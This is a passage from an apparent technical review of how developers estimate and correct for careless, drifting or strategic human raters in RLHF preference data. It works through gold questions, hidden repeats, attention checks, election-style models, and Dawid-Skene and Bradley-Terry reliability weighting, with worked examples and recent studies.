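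To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but a developer who filters out inconsistent raters would get only the first 17 changes.

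A change of 11% would still matter for a safety system, but PluriHarms is an unusually sensitive test. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, with 64% of them near the middle of the intended range of harm, where changing a few scores can flip the majority. Dropping half the raters at random would also flip some labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues report no such control.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes unreliable answers or lenient ones. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Two prompts about pupils' records at the same school received mean scores of 28 and 51, because one asked only how the school handles grades and the other asked which personal details it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues treat that difference as correct in their analysis of wording, yet a rater whose scores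 reflect it gets a higher inconsistency ratio. A rater who gives every privacy prompt an 80 gets a ratio of zero for that theme. The measure therefore partly reflects whether raters judge by topic or judge each request.

That could explain why the more consistent raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude instead that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, citing a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and their mean harm score. Carelessness could also explain the correlation. Random scores on a 0–100 scale average 50, so on prompts that attentive people place well above 50, careless people look lenient without holding lenient views. The correlation fits all of these explanations, and no outside standard establishes how harmful each prompt is.

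Filtering does not seem to remove a particular demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, politics and other traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm scores, but rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation. The more immediate risk is that a filter removes an opinion, because it drops many of the raters who considered the prompts less harmful.

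In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one curator describes quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular along with bad text. Other checks depend less on a rater's opinions. A lenient rater and a strict one can both pass an attention test, for example. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers used attention tests and reviews of written reasons, among other methods, to remove more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks. Showing raters the same prompt twice would be a fairer test of consistency than comparing their scores on different prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such repeats, but say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves a reward model.

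### Raters whose judgement shifts as they work

Lambert notes that preferences can drift during labelling. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that changes in raters' mood, attention and emotional control under strain can bias a whole dataset. Raters who click at random because they are exhausted are ordinary careless raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with raters who sincerely report a preference that has shifted, so removing every insincere answer would not remove the bias.

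Their model is another version of the mixture formula. If a fraction f of answers comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes the probability of choosing A by δ, then

P = p + f·δ

The average shift f·δ, where f is the share of answers affected and δ is the shift in each, does not shrink as the number of raters grows. In one example, 20% of answers shift by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split to 53% and creates a score difference of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the trained model's odds of writing the favoured answer rise by a factor of 3.3. The shift could be close to zero on factual questions and large on prompts about grief or abuse, so a check of average quality might miss it.

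The answers of raters who work for the same company on similar material may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect with a standard formula for clustered surveys. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the preference estimate less precise than it would be if the raters were independent, but it does not increase the average bias. Raters in a group whose answers shift together can also agree closely on a distorted answer.

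The algebra is sound, but every number in these examples is illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure f, δ or the correlation in any preference dataset. Their evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, with little from people who compare answers. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown this strain changes preference labels.

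They predict that raters exposed to more distressing content will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation, and that models trained on those ratings will write that way mostly when users are in distress. Testing the first prediction requires rater records that companies keep private. A warm chatbot would be weak evidence for the second, because its developer may have wanted it to be warm.

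Their planned pilot study would compare answers to 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. The pilot cannot test how human strain affects ratings, because another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's DPO stage.

Timestamped preference data could provide a more direct test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would treat stable choices over time, after accounting for prompt topics, model versions and instructions, as evidence against their hypothesis. Drift alone would not confirm it, because people also learn from doing the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz et al. (2026) examine whether 25 annotators learn this way, counting better work, or equally good work in less time, as a gain in competence. If choices change over a long shift, a developer would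 need to know whether the raters were tiring or improving, but preference records rarely contain enough information about working conditions to tell.

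## Estimating the share of sincere raters

The sincere share, s, is hard to find, but a developer who knew it could easily correct for raters who flip coins. The mixture formula rearranges to p = 0.5 + (P − 0.5)/s, so with a sincere share of 0.8, a 66% vote for answer A corrects to the original 70%.

### Why win rates are not enough

Suppose A wins 66% of the comparisons on the jumper pair and the insincere raters flip coins. All the raters could be sincere, with 66% of them preferring A. The result would be the same if 80% were sincere and 70% of those preferred A, or if 40% were sincere and 90% of those preferred A. In all three cases s·(p − 0.5) equals 0.16, where s is the share of raters who are sincere and p is the share of sincere raters who prefer A. More votes would give a more precise estimate of this product but would not separate its two factors, so s is not *identifiable* from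 win rates. The true score difference would be 0.66, 0.85 or 2.20, respectively, in the three cases.

Win rates set a lower bound on s, the share of sincere raters, if insincere raters pick either answer with equal probability. At most 100% of sincere raters can prefer A, so s must be at least 0.32 here. A pair that one answer wins 88% of the time raises the bound to 0.76. The bound doesn't hold if insincere raters all pick the longer answer, because they can then produce a lopsided vote by themselves.

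The Bradley-Terry model requires score differences to add up, and coin-flippers make them depart slightly from that rule. With 20% coin-flippers, the earlier gaps of 1.0 between B and C and between C and D shrink to 0.78 each, which predicts that B will win 82.5% of its comparisons with D. B actually wins only 80.5%. A developer could work backwards from this shortfall to s, but two percentage points is a weak signal, and real preferences need not follow the model that closely. If people judge B against D by different criteria than B against C, the same shortfall can appear without any careless raters.

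*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) addresses a similar problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where the unknown is who responds rather than who is sincere. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 30 thumbs up and 70 thumbs down. This could happen if 30% of users were satisfied and 10% of all users responded. It could also happen if 75% were satisfied but only 4% of them responded, compared with 28% of dissatisfied users. The paper simulated such feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a substitute for true satisfaction. Without outside information, its statistical models misestimated the satisfaction rate by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough information about how often thumbs-up ratings arrive and how heavily thumbs-down ratings outweigh them, the best model's error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

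More flexible models still need an outside assumption. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model in which each comparison has its own reliability weight, the probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. With a free weight for each comparison, the model could account for any choice it failed to predict by giving it a low weight, so the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable.

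### Gold questions

A *gold question* is a comparison with an answer known in advance, which the developer slips in among the ordinary ones. One of the two answers about the jumper might recommend boiling it, for example. If sincere raters get gold questions right with probability g and coin-flippers get half of them right, the overall pass rate G gives

s = (G − 0.5) / (g − 0.5)

If sincere raters answer 95% of gold questions correctly, the rest guess at random between two options, and the whole group answers 86% correctly, then the share of sincere raters is s = (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.8. Developers can also use gold questions to screen individual raters. If passing requires eight correct answers out of ten, about 99% of sincere raters pass, but only about 5% of those who guess at random do.

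The difficulty is that most preference comparisons have no right answer. A company can use an expert's choices instead, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how informative that would be. They assume that a rater is careful on a fraction η of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters prefer A with probability p, and the expert does with probability p_e, then the rater and the expert agree with probability

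(1 + c·η) / 2, where c = 4(p − 0.5)(p_e − 0.5)

The number c is large when a careful rater and the expert both find the choice clear-cut. On the jumper pair, with an expert who also has a 70% chance of preferring A, c is only 0.16. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. Distinguishing these two raters with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 10,000 such comparisons. If careful raters and the expert each have a 95% chance of preferring A, about 190 comparisons are enough.

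Liu and colleagues used known or estimated preference probabilities for four real preference datasets to calculate how many of a rater's answers an expert would have to check, in the best case, to judge the rater reasonably well. Three of the datasets consist mostly of close calls and require between 100 and 500 checks. The fourth, Skywork, has mostly clear preferences and requires far fewer. For a rater who completes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly assessment could mean checking several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but would then have to assess the experts.

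Obvious gold questions avoid this problem, but they test only whether raters notice obvious errors. A rater who skims may notice the advice to boil a jumper and still miss an error deep in a technical answer. If careless raters pass 80% of the gold questions instead of the assumed 50%, the group's pass rate in the example rises to 92%, and the formula gives a sincere share of 0.93 when the true share is still 0.8. Harder questions would catch more skimming, but they would also fail more sincere raters who disagree with the question writer.

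### Hidden repeats

A *hidden repeat* shows a rater the same comparison twice without notice. It needs no right answer, because the developer compares the rater only with themselves. If sincere raters repeat their choice with probability a and coin-flippers do so half the time, the observed consistency is s·a + (1 − s)·0.5, which rearranges to

s = (observed consistency − 0.5) / (a − 0.5)

Suppose sincere raters repeat their answer 90% of the time, and the developer observes a consistency of 82%. Then the share of sincere raters is s = (0.82 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8. Liu and colleagues use the same formula with different symbols. They write the sincere raters' repeat rate, a, as 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that a careful rater guesses, so 90% corresponds to δ = 0.2.

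If the 82% comes from 1,000 raters who each saw one repeat, its 95% confidence interval runs from 79.6% to 84.4%, and the interval for s runs from 0.74 to 0.86. With only 100 raters, the interval for s would run from 0.61 to 0.99. Giving 100 raters ten repeats each would also yield 1,000 repeats, but ten answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of ten people. If 80 of those raters are always sincere and the other 20 always careless, the interval for s runs from 0.70 to 0.90.

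All these intervals assume that sincere raters are 90% consistent. The table shows how the 1,000-rater estimate changes if they are more or less consistent. The last column applies the resulting s to the 66% vote on the jumper pair.

| Consistency of sincere raters | Estimated s | 95% interval | Sincere raters who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 66% |
| 85% | 0.91 | 0.85–0.98 | 67.5% |
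| 90% | 0.80 | 0.74–0.86 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.76 | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.59–0.69 | 75% |

An error of five percentage points in the assumed consistency changes s by about 0.1, more than the margin of error from sampling 1,000 raters. If the true figure is below 82%, the formula gives a sincere share above 1, and the developer at least learns that the assumption was wrong.

There is no standard value for a. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, but they compare checking methods at several assumed values instead of measuring it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists even among raters who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. In the PRISM dataset, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of near-identical items. Across all raters combined the figure was only 20%, so raters with many such items must have been much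 more consistent than those with few. Scores on a 100-point scale can't be converted into a repeat rate for choices between A and B, but these results make it risky to assume 90% without a trial.

The right value of a also depends on why sincere raters split 70 to 30. If each of them has a settled taste, they will repeat their choice almost every time. If each of them wavers and picks A on 70% of occasions, they will repeat their choice only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin-flippers. The Bradley-Terry model fits both cases equally well. A developer could estimate a by watching a small group rate the same kinds of pairs as in the real project, though people may be more careful than usual under supervision.

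Liu and colleagues' formula also assumes that a rater is either careful both times or careless both times. If attention instead varies independently between the two showings, a repeat is informative only when the rater was careful on both. The 80% is then the chance of being careful both times, and the share of careful answers is its square root, 89%.

Even so, repeats are much more efficient than expert checks on divisive pairs. On comparisons like the jumper pair, 1,000 repeats determine the careful share to within about 0.06 if a is known, compared with about 0.38 for 1,000 expert checks.

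The developer should swap the positions of the answers on half of the repeats, since someone who always clicks on the right is perfectly consistent when the positions stay the same and perfectly inconsistent when they change. The gap between showings should be long enough for the rater to forget the pair, but not so long that their taste changes. Repeats have to be planned from the start. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, so nobody can run this calculation on them afterwards.

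### Agreement between raters

On a single pair, the average agreement between raters adds no information beyond the vote. With a 66% to 34% vote on the jumper, two random raters agree 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), whether the group is fully sincere or includes coin-flippers. Individual raters' records across many comparisons are more useful. On pairs where 95% of sincere raters prefer the same answer, a sincere rater agrees with a random colleague 82% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time.

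*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses such records to estimate each rater's accuracy, with a type of method that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). The method starts with a rough probability that each answer is the truly preferred one. From these it estimates how often each rater chose the preferred answer, then uses the raters' accuracy to revise the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Suppose the current probability that A is the preferred answer is 0.9 in one comparison and 0.6 in another, and a rater chose A only in the first. The rater's estimated rate of choosing A when A is preferred is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

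The method suits tasks that have correct answers, such as labelling photographs. For the jumper pair, it would count the 30% who sincerely prefer B as inaccurate, and a person with unusual but consistent tastes could get the same accuracy score as someone who flips coins. It also works best when raters make their mistakes independently. If a fifth of raters paste every comparison into the same chatbot, those raters will agree almost perfectly, and the method may score them as the most accurate in the project.

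### Sorting raters into classes

A *class-mixture model* assumes that raters fall into a few types and estimates the size and behaviour of each type together. With m hidden repeats per rater, a two-class model gives the chance that a rater is consistent on exactly k of them as

P(k) = s·Bin(k; m, a) + (1 − s)·Bin(k; m, b)

where Bin(k; m, a) is the binomial probability of k successes in m tries with success rate a, and b is the consistency of careless raters. The developer no longer has to assume that a is 90% and b is 50%, because the spread of results across raters determines both. Three repeats per rater are enough in principle. They produce four possible counts, from zero to three, and so three independent proportions from which to find three unknowns.

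The spread also shows whether s is the share of raters who are sincere or the share of answers that are. An average consistency of 82% could come from a group in which 80% of raters are always sincere and 20% are always careless, or from one in which every rater is careless a fifth of the time. With ten repeats each, 18% of raters in the first group would be consistent on six or fewer, compared with 9% in the second. A developer could remove the careless raters from the first group, but shorter shifts might help more in the second, where no rater is more careless than the others.

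Classifying individual raters is less certain than estimating the size of each class. If the two-class model is right, a rater with eight consistent answers out of ten has a 95% chance of being sincere. With seven the chance is 66%, and with six it is 18%. A developer who dismissed everyone with seven or fewer would lose some sincere raters, and would lose more if the harder repeats happened to go to the same people.

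Real raters may not form distinct classes. A two-class model will still divide a continuous spread like the one in PluriHarms into two classes, at a line imposed by the model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) instead models competence as a matter of degree while learning the reward scores. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that better noise models are enough, because a single reliability scale does not separate answers that contain no information about the rater's values from answers that depend on the question's wording.

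### Response times and click patterns

Psychologists who study careless survey responding use several checks that work on data a developer already has or can easily collect. They look for people who finish too fast to have read the questions, give long strings of identical answers, contradict themselves on similar questions, or ignore an instruction such as "choose 'strongly agree' for this item". None of these checks catches everyone. If a check flags a fraction h of careless raters and wrongly flags a fraction e of sincere ones, and it flags a fraction F of the whole group, then

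s = (h − F) / (h − e)

A check that catches 60% of careless raters and wrongly flags 5% of sincere ones would flag 16% of the jumper group, which gives a sincere share of s = 0.44/0.55 = 0.8. Treating the 16% as the careless share would be too optimistic, since the estimated careless share is 20%.

In the music experiment by Cen and colleagues, 50 of the 722 participants who had no technical problems, or 6.9%, failed at least two attention checks. If the checks caught 90% of careless participants and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, the careless share was 5.6%. If they caught only half and flagged nobody wrongly, it was 13.9%. The participants spent a short session listening to music, so neither figure is a good estimate for people who compare long technical answers for a living.

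The noise rate of a preference dataset, another common figure, is even less suitable because it can include sincere disagreement. Liu and colleagues cite several works that found rates above 20%. On the jumper pair, 30% of an entirely sincere group would count as noise if the majority's choice were the standard.

Reading speed sets a lower limit on the time needed to compare two answers in full. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, so a rater who chooses after 20 seconds cannot have read both in full. The choice may still be sincere, for example if one answer opens with a refusal. A long response time is weak evidence of care, since the rater may have left the room.

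A test for strings of identical clicks needs a threshold too. When the developer randomises positions, a sincere rater's clicks fall on the left or right like coin tosses. In 100 comparisons, about 9% of sincere raters will choose the same side ten times in a row at some point, but only about 0.3% will do so 15 times. The test can find people who always press the same button but not people who click at random, because random clicks form the same pattern as a sincere rater's.

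### Who passes the checks

Each check detects a particular kind of behaviour, and several kinds of insincere rating leave no trace in any of them.

| Behaviour | Obvious gold questions | Hidden repeats with swapped positions | Times and click patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips coins | Right half the time | Consistent half the time | Often very fast |
| Always clicks on the right | Right half the time | Consistent half the time | Long strings of one button |
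| Always picks the longer answer | Right when the longer answer is | Consistent | Often fast |
| Reports the opposite of every preference | Almost always wrong | Consistent | Normal |
| Submits a chatbot's choices | Mostly right | Mostly consistent | Normal if the rater waits |
| Misreports only to steer the model | Right | Consistent | Normal |

Comparing the gold-question and hidden-repeat estimates can be more informative than using either alone. Suppose 20% of raters report the opposite of every preference. They get 5% of gold questions right, so the overall pass rate is 77% and the gold-question formula gives a sincere share of 0.6. But they answer repeated questions as consistently as sincere raters, so the hidden-repeat formula gives a share of 1. Raters who answer at random would lower both estimates equally, so a large gap suggests that some raters are choosing the worse answer on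 purpose.

Outsourced answers can raise the estimated share of sincere raters when they should lower it. If 20% of raters submit the choices of a chatbot that makes the same choice on a repeated pair 95% of the time, the group's consistency rises to 91%, and the hidden-repeat formula gives a sincere share slightly above 1. A developer might get a better estimate by using pairs on which chatbots and people are known to differ. If 10% of supervised people prefer B on such pairs but a popular chatbot picks it 95% of the time, an unexpectedly high vote for B would suggest outsourcing. However, raters with unusual tastes would produce the same vote, and raters who use a different chatbot might go undetected.

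Strategic raters are even harder to find because they have good reason to do well on the checks. They read both answers and have stable preferences. They gain nothing by endorsing plainly bad advice, so they answer gold questions correctly. They misreport only on pairs where a false answer serves their purpose, and they give the same false answer if the pair is repeated. A rater who always votes for brevity to make future models brief gives the same answers as one who sincerely prefers the brief answer every time.

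### Changing what raters believe

A search of the research literature found no paper that estimates the share of strategic raters in AI preference data. An experiment could at least provide a lower bound on that share, because strategic raters choose their answers based on the effects they expect those answers to have.

Suppose a developer tells a random half of the raters that their choices will train the next model, and the other half that their choices will only test the website. In the group that expects no training, 30% choose B, the short answer about the jumper. In the group that expects training, 38% do. Each rater would give some answer under either belief, so the difference of eight points equals the share of raters whom the prospect of training moves to B, minus the share whom it moves to A. At least 8% must therefore change their answer. In general, if the proportions choosing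 B are P₁ with training and P₀ without,

|P₁ − P₀| ≤ share who change their answer ≤ min(P₁ + P₀, 2 − P₁ − P₀)

The upper limit here is 68%, too high to be of much use. The lower limit can be far below the true share, because raters who steer in opposite directions cancel each other out. If 10% of raters switch to B to get briefer models and another 10% switch to A to get more thorough ones, the groups will not differ at all. With 500 raters in each group, the eight-point difference also has a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 14 points.

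The bound applies to yes/no outcomes, whereas the 3.6 extra likes and dislikes in the music experiment are an average. Everyone could have added a few, or a third of the listeners could have added 11 each. Cen and colleagues note that average effects don't show how many people behave strategically. The bound can be applied to one of their survey questions, though. Participants told that the algorithm would focus on likes and dislikes were 23 percentage points more likely to report afterwards that they had "probably" or "definitely" changed their behaviour between sessions. Subject to sampling error, the information therefore changed the answer of at least 23% of people, but that answer is only a self-report.

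In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played a version of the ultimatum game in which they made real choices to accept or reject offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, but treated higher offers much the same.

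The paper plots acceptance rates instead of stating them, so any bound taken from it would be approximate. Participants who were training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and the control group did not, so the difference between the groups may include people who rejected unfair offers because they felt watched. The researchers did not tell participants how the AI would learn, which makes it hard to say what answer a strategic person should have given.

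A version for preference data would need safeguards against similar problems. Raters who think their answers don't matter may stop reading, which would move their votes towards an even split and look like a change in strategy. Hidden repeats in both groups would help reveal this. The developer also shouldn't test the same people first with training and then without, since Treiman and colleagues later found that the changed behaviour persisted after the training ended. People who steer algorithms out of habit may also do so in the control group, which Cen and colleagues point out would make the measured effect smaller.

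Professional raters are unlikely to believe that their answers won't be used for training. A developer could instead tell all of them the truth about the training and vary how much their answers count, for example by giving one group's choices ten times the weight of the other's. The difference between the groups' answers would be a lower bound on the share of raters who respond to having more influence, since it would miss anyone who misreports equally at both weights. A clear difference would not prove that raters were answering strategically, because a rater who feels more responsible might read more carefully and change their mind.

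### Estimates from elections

Political scientists face a similar problem when they study voters who abandon their favourite party because it has little chance of winning. They can't rerun an election with voters holding different beliefs about each party's chances, so some estimate how each voter would have voted if sincere. They use a *random utility model*, in which a voter's benefit from each party depends on measured factors, such as the distance between the voter's political views and the party's, plus a random term. A sincere voter chooses the party with the highest benefit. The Bradley-Terry model is a simple random utility model with two options.

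Researchers usually include measures of how much a voter stands to gain by voting strategically in their models of vote choice. *Strategic Votes and Sincere Counterfactuals* proposes a way to estimate the model without these measures and to infer the sincere choices of people who voted strategically. Using post-election survey data from Spain, the paper estimates strategic voting at about 2.19%.

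These estimates depend on the choice model correctly describing how sincere voters choose. If it leaves out something that matters to them, such as a candidate's reputation, it can misclassify a sincere vote as strategic. The estimates also depend on people remembering their vote and reporting it truthfully after the election. And the strategic share can be much higher among voters with a reason to be strategic than among all voters. If only a tenth of voters favoured a party with no chance of winning, 2.19% of the electorate would be 22% of that group.

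Applying the method to preference data would require a separate measure of what raters like, but the obvious source is their own choices, whose sincerity is in question. Voters can also see from polls which parties are likely to lose, whereas a rater seldom knows how others have voted on a pair or how a developer will combine the answers. This lack of information may make strategic rating rarer than strategic voting, or it may lead raters to exaggerate on every comparison because they can't tell which ones matter.

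## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

An estimate of the sincere share describes raters as a group. A developer who can see how each rater voted on many comparisons can also give each one a *reliability weight*, a number that sets how much that rater's answers count. Careful raters then have more influence than raters who answer at random, whose votes count for little.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

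Suppose that one of the two answers in every comparison contains a factual error, and that the developer knows how often each rater spots it. Suppose also that raters make their mistakes independently, and that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer. A vote for A by a rater with accuracy q then multiplies the odds that A is better by q/(1 − q), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each vote is

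w = ln(q / (1 − q))

A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. One rater at 90% therefore narrowly outweighs five at 60%, whose weights add up to 2.03. If the strong rater picks A and the other five all pick B, A is the better answer only 54% of the time. But those five rarely all agree, and over many comparisons the weighted vote among these six people finds the better answer 90% of the time, compared with 77% for a plain majority vote (counting a tie as half).

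A rater who flips a coin is right 50% of the time and has a weight of zero. A rater who picks the better answer only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so the developer should treat their vote for A as strong evidence for B. Raters who always report the opposite of their preference are as informative as sincere raters if the developer knows who they are.

### Learning the answers and the accuracies together

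In practice the developer knows neither how accurate the raters are nor which answer in each comparison is better. Knowing the better answers would make it easy to calculate the raters' accuracy, which could in turn be used to weight their votes and infer the better answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once. They studied patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may not be available. For comparisons, the method can start with the majority's choice in each comparison. It then alternates, as in the earlier example, between estimating each rater's error rates and revising the probable answers.

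The table follows the estimates for the six raters above if they all judge the same very large set of comparisons.

| Stage | Estimated accuracy of the 90% rater | Estimated accuracy of each 60% rater | Probability that the 90% rater is right when the other five disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 77% | 68% | 7% |
| One more round | 77% | 64% | 15% |
| Four more rounds | 80% | 62% | 26% |
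| After many rounds | 90% | 60% | 54% |

Comparing raters with the majority labels overstates the weaker raters' reliability, because their own votes help decide the majority. Later rounds correct this because the weaker raters agree with the strong one 58% of the time, but with each other only 52% of the time. The estimates take dozens of rounds to get close to the true values. Dawid and Skene describe the general procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM), as "slow but sure". Each round's estimates fit the votes at least as well as those from the round before, but the method can still settle on a solution that isn't the best available.

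The full method estimates how often each rater gives each response for each possible true answer, so it can correct for habits. Suppose a developer records each vote as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B. One rater votes "longer" on 95% of the comparisons where the longer answer is better, but also on 60% of those where the shorter one is. A "longer" vote from this rater is weak evidence, with a weight of ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46. A "shorter" vote goes against the rater's habit and has a weight of ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08. The correction fails if most raters share the habit, because the majority labels then contain it from the start.

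### Reliability in the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid and Skene's method takes each comparison separately and ignores how close the two answers are. Adding a reliability parameter to the Bradley-Terry model removes this limitation. For a rater with reliability ρ,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(r_A − r_B)))

On the jumper pair, where the score difference is 0.85, a rater with ρ = 1 picks A 70% of the time. A rater with ρ = 0.5 picks A 60% of the time, one with ρ = 0 chooses at random, and one with ρ = −1 reverses the usual preference, picking A only 30% of the time. The developer estimates the scores and reliabilities together, usually by alternating between them as in Dawid and Skene's method.

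This method can estimate only relative reliability, because doubling every score difference and halving every rater's ρ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove that this rescaling and adding a constant to all scores are the only ambiguities, as long as at least two scores differ. A developer can therefore learn that one rater is twice as sensitive to quality as another. But if all raters are careless on a fifth of their comparisons, the model gives them equal reliability and leaves the score differences as shrunken as before, so correcting the shrinkage still requires an estimate of s.

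Xu and colleagues developed their version for AI systems that act as judges, and it allows only positive reliabilities. In their simulations, when a ranking ignored differences between judges, its 95% confidence intervals missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the estimates stayed biased while the intervals shrank. When each judge had a reliability parameter, the intervals were narrower and covered the true scores about 95% of the time at every sample size.

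Crowd-BT, an older model published in 2013, assumes that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with a certain probability and reverses it otherwise. Someone who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons fits this exactly, because they follow the model 90% of the time and reverse it 10% of the time. On a pair where 95% of sincere raters agree, that person votes with them 86% of the time. The scaled model, with ρ chosen to match the same person's 66% on the jumper pair, would predict 91%. Xu and colleagues argue that reversal suits random or hostile workers, whereas AI judges differ mainly in how small a difference they can detect. Tired but honest people may also resemble the AI judges. The two models performed almost equally well in the one comparison on real human data described below.

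### Three methods from 2026

Three recent papers build on these models. Agarwal and colleagues fit the scaled Bradley-Terry model with an algorithm that needs no gold questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses Dawid and Skene's method to prepare data for training chatbots, in a procedure called RGPO. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to score finished AI systems.

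| Source | Model | Data from real raters | Largest share of simulated bad raters | Change from the unweighted baseline on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Bradley-Terry with a reliability from −1 to 1 for each rater | 250,249 comparisons of faces by age (4,091 raters) and 11,763 of texts by reading difficulty (624 raters) | 44.4% when added to real raters, about half in fully simulated data | Pairs in the correct order: 79.0% to 79.2% for faces, 68.0% to 69.6% for texts |
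| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* | Dawid-Skene, then training weighted by agreement | 10,461 comparisons of AI answers (227 raters) and 11,824 without rater identities | None | Win rate of one DPO-trained model on the Arena-Hard benchmark: 43.7% to 46.6% |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Dawid-Skene with the final probabilities kept | 6,710 judgements of six chatbots (65 raters) and three other datasets | 40% | Typical change in a chatbot's rank when some raters drop out: 0.26 to 0.20 places |

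Agarwal and colleagues' method achieves small gains on real raters. This is partly to be expected on the face dataset, because its creators had already removed raters who failed gold questions about people with very different ages. The flipping model, Crowd-BT, came within 0.04 percentage points of their method on faces and did slightly better than it on texts, with 70.0%.

The evidence for a large benefit comes from simulated raters whom Agarwal and colleagues added to the real ones. They tested raters who choose at random, always pick the same side, or invert their answers, as well as an equal mixture of all three, with up to eight simulated raters for every ten real people. The unweighted rankings became substantially less accurate, while methods with a reliability parameter lost much less accuracy. These tests show that the model can detect crude misbehaviour among people who are mostly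 trying to find a correct answer. Both datasets ask questions with correct answers rather than questions of taste, since a face has a true age and the texts have standard reading levels.

RGPO deals with the right kind of data, since its raters compared chatbot answers for helpfulness. It gives each comparison three possible true labels, A, B or tie, and drops those for which a tie is most probable. For the rest, it measures how strongly the reliable raters agree, using

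agreement = 1 + P_A log₂ P_A + P_B log₂ P_B

where P_A and P_B are the reliability-weighted shares of votes for each answer. The result is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A further formula turns this into a training weight between 0.50 and 0.88. If all raters were equally reliable, a 70% to 30% vote like the one on the jumper pair would have an agreement of 0.12 and a training weight of 0.56, so it would count 63% as much as a unanimous one.

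The experiments covered two small language models, each trained on both datasets with DPO and two related methods. The paper reports 36 scores with RGPO, of which 32 are higher than without it and four are lower. It marks 15 of the increases as statistically significant. The largest gains came with the training method SimPO, which had performed very poorly on the second dataset. In one case, SimPO had cut a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO recovered much of that loss, raising the win rate to 26.1%, but the model still scored lower than it had without preference training.

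It is less clear that identifying unreliable raters caused the gains, because RGPO also removed many close calls. It classified 29% of the first dataset as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote. Instead removing the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about raised the DPO-trained model's score on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's improvement. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, this filter achieved only a fifth of RGPO's improvement in the length-adjusted score. Estimating reliability therefore seems to help more than removing doubtful comparisons alone. However, both benchmarks use AI models as judges, and the paper reports no test of whether people prefer the resulting chatbots.

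Bonagiri and colleagues start from majority labels, estimate each rater's error rates in the same way, and then give each answer a probability-weighted credit instead of a single label. Correct answers earn full credit, partly correct answers half, and wrong answers none. An answer that is correct with probability 0.5, partly correct with probability 0.3 and wrong with probability 0.2 therefore gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. A chatbot's score is its average credit. They want the ranking of chatbots to stay the same when some of the raters change.

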